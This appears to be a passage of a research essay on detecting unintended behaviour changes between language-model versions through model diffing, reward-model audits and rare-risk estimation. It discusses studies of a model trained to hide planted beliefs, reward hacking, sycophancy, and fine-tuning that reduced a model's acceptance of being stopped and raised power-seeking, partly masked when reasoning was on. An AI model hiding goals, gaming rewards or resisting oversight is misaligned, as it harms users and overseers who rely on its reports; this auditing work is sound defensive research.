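A language model asked to find differences between two batches of answers may report some even when both batches came from the same model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a blind test. Prompts are grouped by subject, and a language model usually reads 20 pairs of answers from one group and proposes a single hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another model then sees the hypothesis and one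 new answer at a time, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model or the other. A hypothesis passes if the scores for the two models' answers differ significantly after controlling the false discovery rate at 5%.

The test produced few findings where Pope and colleagues expected little change. One comparison involved a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about values and personality, none of 135 hypotheses passed. When the same pipeline compared a Llama 3.1 model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, 108 of 135 passed.

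It also revealed side effects that its users had no reason to look for. After Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a Llama 3 model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model often drifted into discussing the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. Each hypothesis cost about nine cents to generate and test.

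A hypothesis passes the test if it helps a judge tell the models apart, even if parts of it are false. For example, the hypothesis that the new model is more playful and less accurate could pass on playfulness alone. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses often bundle several traits. A developer who wants to act on one part should test it separately, preferably with a direct count.

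### Comparing models from the inside

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. Both read the same text, and the crosscoder learns one dictionary that must rebuild the activations of each. Every feature i has a separate direction in each model, and the lengths of these directions show how much each model uses it:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

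A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature. A value near 1 suggests that it belongs only to model A, and a value near 0 only to model B.

Many features that appear to exist in only one model are errors. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined features that seemed to exist in a chat model but not its base model, and reports that one of two faults affected most of them in crosscoders with the usual training penalty. The penalty can shrink a feature's direction to zero in a model that does have the concept, or the crosscoder can represent the same concept through different features in the two models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and that these methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a crosscoder meant for narrow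 fine-tuning.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model from the start, so that features in one model's part could not help rebuild the other model's activations. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations and compared models from different companies. In OpenAI's GPT‑OSS‑20B they found a feature they had not expected, which controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3‑8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B.

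Those successes came from a long list of candidate features. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that most features the method marks as exclusive do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Anthropic, which supported the work, warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features. The results also vary by chance between training runs. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four and some narrower political features in only two or three.

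Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged GPT‑4o's sycophancy before release. They did not test this, and in preliminary experiments their method struggled to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Comparing successive versions of GPT‑4o would probably have been more like that than like comparing Qwen with Llama. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) had better results in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* by training a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. The autoencoder found many more features specific to the chat model than a crosscoder did.

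*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs less access. It runs both models over the same ordinary text and compares their logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. The paper tests the method on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, and then to hide them. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

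Developers have all the access these methods need for their own models. Outsiders usually don't.

| Method | What it needs from the two models |
|---|---|
| Language-model pipeline | Answers to the same prompts |
| Sparse autoencoder with a reader | Answers to the same prompts, plus an open reader model |
| Diff Mining | Logits, and the same set of tokens in both models |
| Crosscoder | Internal activations |

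Another method, stage-wise diffing, separates the effect of new training data from the effect of a changed model. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, it requires two checkpoints of the same model and the datasets used to train them, so it is mainly a tool for developers.

### Would any of them have found the goblins?

Suppose the 175% increase in "goblin" in November 2025 was a rise from 1 in 10,000 answers to 2.75 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the new model, the number in Kempf's comparison, would have a 76% chance of not containing the word at all. VibeCheck proposes traits from 60 pairs of answers over three rounds, and the chance that any of them contains the word is about 2%. Jiang's method would discard the change even with unlimited answers, because its threshold of three percentage points is about 170 times the size of the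 rise.

The later surge would have been easier to find, though still not easy. If 40 in 10,000 answers in the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins, 1,000 answers would contain about four mentions. A language model might describe one of these answers as "uses a goblin metaphor" and another as "more whimsical", among thousands of other descriptions. The pipeline would more likely report that the new version was more playful. That would be true, but it might have raised no concern because OpenAI wanted the Nerdy personality to be playful.

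Reading more answers helps but takes more computation. If token use grows in proportion to the number of pairs, a language-model pipeline would need roughly 260 to 340 million tokens for a replay of 200,000 conversations, judging by Jiang's comparison of two models, and the reader model would process about 70 million. A developer using the reader model would also have to lower the three-point threshold, and the dictionary would need a feature close to "goblin". A program can count every word in the same answers with very little computation. It makes more sense to run the word search on all the answers and use the language model only to explain the words that the search flags.

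Diff Mining could find a word that neither model writes. A rare token whose probability rises by 175% gains about 1 point in its logit relative to the other tokens. If that happened at most positions, the token might appear on many of the lists even if it remained too unlikely to be sampled. But a new release changes the probabilities of many tokens at once, and others may rise more. The rise may also be confined to playful explanations, which are rare in ordinary web text. Kocher and colleagues found that Spanish or multilingual text revealed a belief about Spanish answers, so a developer might do better to run the method on replayed conversations from each personality. Their success with the planted beliefs may not extend to a slight habit.

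Both versions of a model can represent the concept of a goblin, so a crosscoder would probably classify the goblin feature as shared. The Transformer Circuits Thread reports that shared features whose directions differ between the models often respond to single tokens in specific contexts. A developer who inspected only the features exclusive to one version could therefore miss a change in how the model uses a familiar word.

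All these methods depend on prompts that bring the behaviour out. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* proposes agents that write their own prompts and follow up on what they see, because a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences. An agent that saw a goblin mentioned in one Nerdy answer could ask for 50 more explanations in the same style, but only if it recognised that first mention as unusual.

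### True, frequent and important

A difference can be real and rare, or common and trivial. Kempf and colleagues report accuracy and frequency separately because earlier work had combined them into one score, which works out as

$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time. A developer looking for a reward defect would treat these two results very differently.

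Neither number measures how important a difference is. Most developers would look into harmful advice before greater use of tables. Yet the hypothesis that the fine-tuned Qwen gives harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts (17 of 500), while the hypothesis that Gemini uses more tables applied to 11.4%.

Kempf and colleagues also asked three language models to rate how interesting each hypothesis would be if it were true, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings depended heavily on wording. A plain statement that Qwen gives "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice averaged 2.67. The sparse autoencoder's version, which described advice as counter-intuitive, potentially harmful and overconfident, averaged 4.33. A developer who read only hypotheses rated 3 or higher would have seen only the second, although both describe much the same behaviour.

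User preferences can't settle whether a difference is a reward defect either. VibeCheck treats a trait as more useful if it predicts which answers people prefer, but the users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the sycophantic GPT‑4o. The developer has to decide, because its aims determine what counts as a defect. Qwen's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, for instance, may not be a mistake from its developer's point of view, though outsiders can still object to what the developer wants.

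To make the decision well, a developer needs to record which changes it intended before anyone sees the results. It also needs people with time to read examples of the changes it didn't intend. In November 2025, OpenAI already had the count for "goblin" and was not especially alarmed by it, so better diffing would not have been enough.

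## Tracing a shift in the outputs to the reward that caused it

Once a developer decides that a change matters, the next step is to find its cause, because each cause needs a different repair. A word can become more common because a reward favours it, because the fine-tuning examples contain it, or because someone rewrote the system prompt. The decoding settings, which control how the product picks each token from the model's probabilities, can also make rare words more common by allowing more randomness.

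### Ruling out the prompt and the settings

The system prompt and decoding settings are the easiest causes to check, because the developer doesn't have to examine the training. The developer runs the old and new models on the same recorded conversations, each with the old prompt and settings and then with the new ones. The invented figures below show how many times a word appears per 10,000 answers.

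| | Old prompt and settings | New prompt and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| New model | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Almost all of the rise comes with the new model, so something in its training probably caused it. If the word became common only when the new model ran with the new setup, the cause would be a combination of the two. For example, training might have made the model respond more strongly to a request for playfulness.

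### Comparing scores on the same task

To test a particular reward, a developer can take answers that the model wrote during training and compare the scores of those with and without the word. Over T tasks, the average reward uplift is

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\bar r_t^{\,\text{with}} - \bar r_t^{\,\text{without}}\right)$$

where each r̄ is an average score for answers to task t. Comparing answers within a task keeps differences in topic out of the result. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for its creature words, though it published only how often the uplift was positive.

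A positive uplift doesn't prove that the reward favors the word itself. Suppose a reward gives lively answers an extra 0.3 and adds nothing for mentioning goblins. If 80% of the answers with goblins are lively, compared with 30% of the others, the word will show an uplift of 0.15. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the exact amplification formula multiplies the word's odds by about 2.4 because it tends to appear in lively answers. The uplift would correctly predict that the word becomes more common, but someone using it to find the cause could repair the wrong part of the reward.

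### Editing one feature at a time

Edited pairs can separate a feature's effect on the score from the effects of features that usually appear with it. The auditor changes only one feature of an answer and scores both versions. For example, in *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the formatting symbols, such as those for headings and bold type, without changing the words. A program checked that no formatting symbols remained. Any difference in score within such a pair should come from the formatting.

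An auditor can swap a single word almost as easily, but the choice of replacement matters. Replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" may lower the score because it spoils a joke, so the auditor can also try "gnome". If the score falls with "nuisance" and stays the same with "gnome", the reward favours whimsy in general.

Testing broader features, such as flattery or vagueness, requires a language model to rewrite the answer, which usually changes other things too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore have a model add the feature and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both texts carry any marks of rewriting. When testing a feature other than length, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for length in choosing the pairs, so that a preference for longer answers doesn't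 distort the result.

Even a perfect edited pair shows only that a feature changes the score, not that the score changed the model. The reward may have had too little weight in training to matter, or the model may have produced the feature too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

### Checkpoints, data and retraining

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can measure the feature's rate in each one. A rise that begins with reinforcement learning suggests that a reward caused it, while a rise during supervised fine-tuning suggests that the examples did, as with Parikh's "serendipity". But several rewards usually take effect at the same checkpoint, so the timing doesn't show which one caused the rise. A reward may also be behind a rise during fine-tuning, because the examples may come from an earlier model that learned the habit from one of the rewards.

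Searching the training data can show where a habit might have come from. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one of two answers used lists or similar structure, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that reproduced those rates would score structured answers 0.64 higher and answers with jargon 0.18 higher, assuming the answers were otherwise equally good. That assumption is doubtful, since structured answers may also have been better in other ways.

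A pattern in the training data doesn't prove that a model learned it. *UNMASK* tests this on classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. In their training data, "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. The paper edits such patterns out of the sentences, sometimes several at once, and concludes that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar classifier, on six. On a sentiment task, the classifiers relied on none of the patterns tested.

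Finding nothing in the preference data is also weak evidence that the reward model didn't cause the shift. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, even when the source and quantity of preference data are the same. The paper traces these differences to the pretrained models, so a developer who searched only the preference pairs would miss this cause.

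Retraining gives the most direct evidence. The developer repeats the run with the suspected reward removed or altered, keeps everything else the same, and measures the outputs again. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* includes such a comparison for length. Training Llama 3 8B on preferences chosen by a reward model made its answers 11% longer than the untrained model's. With a length penalty added to the reward model's scores and nothing else changed, the same procedure made them 20% shorter.

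Cancelling only the suspected feature's uplift is a better test than removing the whole reward. Removing the reward takes away everything else it encouraged and gives the remaining rewards more influence, which is close to what OpenAI thinks went wrong with GPT‑4o. Training results also vary by chance, so one run with the change and one without may not be enough to measure its effect on a rare word. Few developers will want to repeat a full training run to explain a verbal tic, but a shorter run on a smaller model may reveal the cause.

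### What audits of reward models have found

Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs to audit four reward models trained on Skywork data and three general models acting as judges. They tested five features with 100 questions each, and three people judged every pair. Skew is how often a model picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority.

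The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%. Yet structure had the lowest miscalibration for the reward models, around 15%, because people liked it too. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. A strong preference is therefore a poor sign of a defect unless the auditor knows what people prefer. Across all the features, having more of a feature correlated with being preferred at +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, who on balance slightly disliked these additions.

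Like OpenAI's published figure, the skew measures how often the score rises, not by how much. The samples are also small. For any single model, a 60% preference on 100 pairs is only about two standard errors from an even split.

Fein and colleagues audited five reward models from different makers, testing for agreement with the user as well as the length and hedging biases described earlier. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. A newer model had the lowest rate, but another recent one was nearly as bad as the oldest.

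They also found that each reward model gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models, a bias that would be hard to see in any single count. The correlations averaged about 0.1, with some between 0.2 and 0.4. Training on such a reward could shift the frequencies of hundreds of words slightly towards another model's style.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models for a different weakness. They altered the prompts in five ways, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and the answers in five others, such as translating them or replacing words with synonyms. None of these changes should affect which answer is better. For each pair of answers, they measured how far the alteration reduced the probability that the reward model gave to the better one. To judge whether the average drop could be chance, they repeatedly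 flipped the signs of the individual drops at random and recalculated the average. They also controlled the false discovery rate across the ten alterations.

On chat questions, Zang and colleagues conclude that 21 of the 26 reward models did not hold up across both kinds of alteration. Their detailed results show a significant drop under at least one alteration for 22 models, and under both kinds for 15. Synonyms and translation did the most damage. These results are useful for choosing a reward model but offer little help in predicting which words will spread, because a reward model that becomes less certain after a translation does not give extra reward to any particular feature that a developer could count.

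All of these audits begin with someone's list of features. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose its own explanations of why one answer scored higher than another. To test each explanation, a rewriting model adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

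Between 38% and 48% of the proposals passed both tests, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for proposals from GPT‑4o. If the edits moved scores up and down at random, a quarter would pass. So most explanations that a capable model finds plausible fail when someone checks them against the reward. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, He and colleagues extracted six likely defects:

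- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back
- widening the scope of the question
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

Fein and colleagues found that phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" lower the reward score, so one kind of hedge might become rarer while another spreads. A developer should count each kind separately.

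### Running the inference forwards

A developer could also use the reward to predict, before training, which output statistics will rise. One way is to list the features the reward favours, measure how much each one raises the reward, and combine that with the feature's current frequency and the penalty weight β. A more direct way is to have the starting model write many answers to each prompt, score them, and weight each answer by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. The weighted share of answers with a feature is the forecast for the end of training. This method accounts for features that occur together, which editing one feature at a time misses, but the forecast will be poor if a few answers with very high scores carry most of the weight.

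Investigators can build the list by scanning the vocabulary instead of guessing. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes scoring every token in the vocabulary as a reply to a prompt and looking at the highest and lowest scores. A scan like this of a reward for playfulness might have put "goblin" near the top, although a word can score differently inside a long explanation than as the whole answer.

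A short list also makes the later search more sensitive. If the developer tests 20 predicted features instead of 50,000 words, detecting a 175% rise in a feature that starts in 1 in 10,000 answers takes about 230,000 answers per version, down from 470,000. The developer would still need the full search to find anything the audit missed.

Published tests cover parts of this procedure, and a company may have run all of it privately. Shapira and colleagues came close to testing the whole procedure when they studied agreement with the user, but they selected among finished answers instead of training a model. Fein and colleagues state that they did not examine whether trained models pick up the biases they measured.

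Zang and colleagues used five reward models that had done well in their audit and five that had done badly. With each, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B normally and another with altered prompts and answers, and GPT‑5 then compared the two copies. The worse a reward model's audit result, the worse the second copy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Much of that correlation comes from choosing reward models from the two ends of the scale. If the bad five had all done worse than the good five in this comparison, but in random order within each group, the correlation would still have averaged about −0.76. The comparison also measured overall quality, so it doesn't show whether an audit can predict that a particular word, format or tone will spread.

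### Symptom and cause

When a reward caused the shift, banning the word in the system prompt removes both the symptom and the warning, while the reward continues to shape the next model. A ban on "goblin" also does nothing about "gremlin" or whatever else the reward reinforces. A ban can still be the right emergency measure when a model is already finished, as GPT‑5.5 was. The developer can then keep the warning by regularly replaying conversations without the ban.

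Changing the reward addresses the cause, and there are several ways to do it. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights 74,508 existing Skywork pairs. The new weights were related to length differences but were not a simple function of them, so discarding the pairs with the largest length gaps would not have the same effect. In six reward models, Sun and colleagues suppressed the internal features that responded to Markdown. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points on test pairs where the worse answer had the better formatting.

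In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the last step of a reward model, which turns its internal representation into a score. They then train one language model with the original reward and another with the edited reward. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the second model's outputs to be less padded and less sycophantic, at similar quality. This is good evidence that repairing a reward can change what a model writes.

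Such repairs assume that the feature is unrelated to quality. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a collection of machine-written summaries in which length had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores. Correcting a judge for length there reduced its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

### Whether repairing one feature leaves the others alone

*Reward Bias Substitution* provides the clearest evidence that it may not. The experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B with a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward, using three penalty sizes and four runs of each. The table compares the results with no penalty to those with the largest penalty.

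| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. The paper attributes this to pressure moving from length to confidence, since a penalty on length discourages hedging and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work things out. In either case, a developer who monitored only length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

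Reward-model benchmarks can miss this too. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examines a published correction that cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of prompts. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers within individual prompts, and three of them had a larger length bias than before. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so the bias within prompts is what shapes the model.

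The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that overcorrects or moves the pressure elsewhere, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The proof pairs one repaired reward with four starting models. The test results are identical in all four cases, but training ends differently in each because the trained models write answers that the fixed set doesn't represent.

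Other repairs have had mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly through improvements in vagueness and jargon. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. They attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* suppresses five style features at once, and both of its reward models became slightly less accurate on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs.

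He and colleagues trained three reward models against the defects they had discovered, and scores on a test of reward hacking rose for all three. One model's sycophancy score fell from 79.5 to 77.1, but it fell further, to 76.2, in a comparison version trained on ordinary preference data. The additional training may therefore have caused the drop, rather than pressure moving from one feature to another. The ordinary data also produced 60% to 70% of the overall gain in each case, so without the comparison the targeted repair would have looked much more effective than it was.

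Correcting several features seems to help somewhat more than correcting one. On three benchmarks, Liu and colleagues gained an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points by correcting the single most influential feature, and 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 by correcting several. But they judged the trained models on quality, length and sycophancy, which might not reveal a shift towards overconfidence.

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published repairs and finds that none reports enough to rule out such a move. Twelve showed that trained models improved but did not report what happened to the other unwanted features. The paper recommends training or selecting answers with the repaired reward, using at least two different starting models, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. A clean result would still cover only the features measured, so a developer that has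 removed a reward for goblins should check the next model for goblins and also repeat the whole-vocabulary search on it.

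## Misalignment that leaves the aggregate statistics unchanged

A new model can match the old one on every count in a dashboard and still behave worse. An output statistic is an average over prompts and answers:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[s(x, y)\right]$$

An aggregate statistic can look the same for two models that behave differently because it doesn't measure what changed, because the sample is too small, or because the prompt mix has too few of the prompts on which the models differ. A better statistic would reveal the difference in the first case, a larger sample in the second, and different prompts in the third.

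A fault is invisible in principle only if the two models being compared give every possible answer to every possible prompt with the same probability. Two such models would also cause the same harm, though further training could still make them diverge. Most of the blind spots below involve faults that some output statistic could, in principle, detect.

### The same total from different answers

Suppose users are right in 60% of the claims they make to a chatbot. The table shows how often two models agree with them.

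| | Users who are right | Users who are wrong | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A's overall agreement rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%. Model B also agrees 60% of the time, but users can't infer from its agreement whether they are right. Computing the rate separately for users who are right and users who are wrong shows a gap of 75 points for model A and none for model B.

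With this mix of users, a 2-point fall in agreement with users who are right cancels a 3-point rise in agreement with users who are wrong. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation can keep the change in the overall agreement rate within normal variation. A developer might also cause the cancellation by accident. If a model has become sycophantic and the developer penalises all agreement until the overall rate returns to its old level, the model may still agree too often with users who are wrong and now agree too rarely with users who are right.

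The labels for which users were right don't have to be perfect. If a grader mislabels 10% of users in each group, model A seems to agree with 85% of right users and 26% of wrong ones, while model B still shows 60% for both. The same split is useful for refusals, hedges and tool calls, which can be right for one request and wrong for another.

### False content in the usual style

An answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine can match a correct answer in length, tone and nearly every word. User ratings may not reveal the error either, because many users can't tell which dose is correct.

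It is unclear how often rewards cause this problem. An influential paper claimed that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people in question-answering and programming tasks. A 2026 ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, criticises the paper's experimental setup and reports that a replication failed in the one setting it tried. But false content can have other causes, and developers need to detect it whatever the cause.

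Detecting this kind of misalignment takes relatively few answers if someone can check each one. Detecting a rise in serious errors from 5% to 10% of answers, with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 580 checked answers per version. An imperfect checker may be good enough. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested a classifier on correct and subtly harmful answers to 200 medical questions. It labelled every correct answer safe and 77% of the harmful ones harmful. Using a checker with those error rates would increase the required sample to only about 770 answers per version.

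This calculation assumes that the checker misses the same share of errors in both versions. If the new model's errors are mostly ones the checker misses, the measured error rate could fall while the true rate rises.

### A defect that every version has

Kaplan points out that a grader's constant bias does no harm when a developer compares two versions. If the grader adds the same error b to both scores, then

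$$(x_{\text{new}} + b) - (x_{\text{old}} + b) = x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}$$

The same subtraction also hides any defect that both versions share. If each agrees with 40% of users who are wrong, the comparison correctly shows no drift. Older baselines and rival models may share the defect too, as with the bias towards the user's own leaning.

The developer then needs a standard that doesn't come from another model. For factual errors, the obvious standard is a rate of zero. Style often has no obvious standard, so it may be easier to audit the reward with edited pairs, which can reveal a defect even if it has been there since the first version.

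### Harm too rare for the sample

Suppose a reward defect raises the rate of some dangerous behaviour from 1 in 10 million answers to 1 in a million. In a replay of 200,000 conversations, the expected number of cases rises from 0.02 to 0.2, far below the detection threshold. In a billion real answers, the expected number rises from 100 to 1,000.

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates without collecting millions of answers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) covered only the chance that a model produces one particular token in response to artificial prompts, but later work covers whole answers.

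One approach is to learn more about each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

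Sampling every prompt 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here p and q are the probabilities of answer yᵢ under the original and altered models, and h is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples from it would most likely contain none. If the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, 500 samples from it contain about 50. Weighting each of these by p/q, which is about 1/1,000, gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model.

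In tests, this matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, on 20 leading questions each. But one rewording of a request raised Llama's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700, so a result for one wording is weak evidence about the others.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the other half of the problem, that a product receives far more prompts than any test contains. They estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, and look at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. If pₙ is the level that about one prompt in n exceeds, extreme value theory suggests that for large n

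$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) \approx c + d \ln n$$

with constants c and d that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. For example, suppose the level is one in a million for 1 prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for 1 prompt in 1,000. The formula then predicts about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on machine-written requests for dangerous information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is rough, but a developer may only need to know whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

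These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. That assumption would fail if people adapted their requests to the model. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's weights. Both methods need a behaviour that someone has already named and a judge or other rule that recognises it, so they can't replace an open-ended search for unknown faults.

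### Behaviour that appears only in some settings

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and companies often shorten or switch off that reasoning to save time and money. Kaplan shows that this setting can hide a large change.

To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5‑9B, a reasoning model, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100% across runs, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Kaplan also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, on some of the same mixtures.

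Each model then answered questions unrelated to medicine. Thirty questions, each asked in six wordings, tested for self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources and powers its task doesn't require. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests tested whether it refuses. A classifier labeled each answer acceptable or unacceptable. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's share of acceptable answers on self-interest and that of a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

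| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

On medical questions that it hadn't seen in training, the model given the 75% dose gave harmful answers 42% of the time with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on. A tester who ran it only with reasoning on would have concluded that the dose had done nothing.

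A larger sample would not have solved the problem, because more questions in the same setting would only have given a more precise estimate of a change near zero. Kaplan ran a null test by having all 40 combinations of model and setting answer the self-interest questions twice. The two runs differed significantly in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance. With reasoning on, the test could detect a change of about 3 points, a tenth of the change that appeared with reasoning off.

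A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment on the 75% model, the drop was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, though Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before it finished. When 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence replaced the reasoning, the drop was about 15 points, compared with 23 without any filler. The filler may also have hidden part of the drop, but that result is less certain.

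Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning to misbehave and then covering it up. Unacceptable reasoning followed by an acceptable answer occurred in under 2% of replies. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning restores some of the effect of the original safety training. Reasoning also brings all the models' scores close to 100%, which leaves less room for differences, but that can't account for a gap of 30 points. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation.

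Measurements of the model's internal activity did detect the change. By the 75% dose, a reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level in the fully harmful model. But fine-tuning on correct advice alone had moved the same reading about twice as far as the additional shift caused by harmful content, so someone who looked only at this reading would have raised an alarm over harmless training.

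A simple count of how often the model used up its token allowance before answering had the same weakness. The original Qwen almost never did so. After training on correct advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and after training on harmful advice, on 40%. The count clearly showed that training had changed the model, but hardly distinguished a good change from a bad one.

A preliminary run covering seven dimensions of behaviour, with reasoning on, also shows how an overall score can hide a change. The fully harmful model's overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, although its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its acceptance of oversight score by about 16. If the other five dimensions had not changed, two falls of that size would have lowered the overall score by only about 5 points, which the run was too small to detect reliably. Because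 picking the largest of several changes tends to exaggerate their size, Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two dimensions. On these, the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

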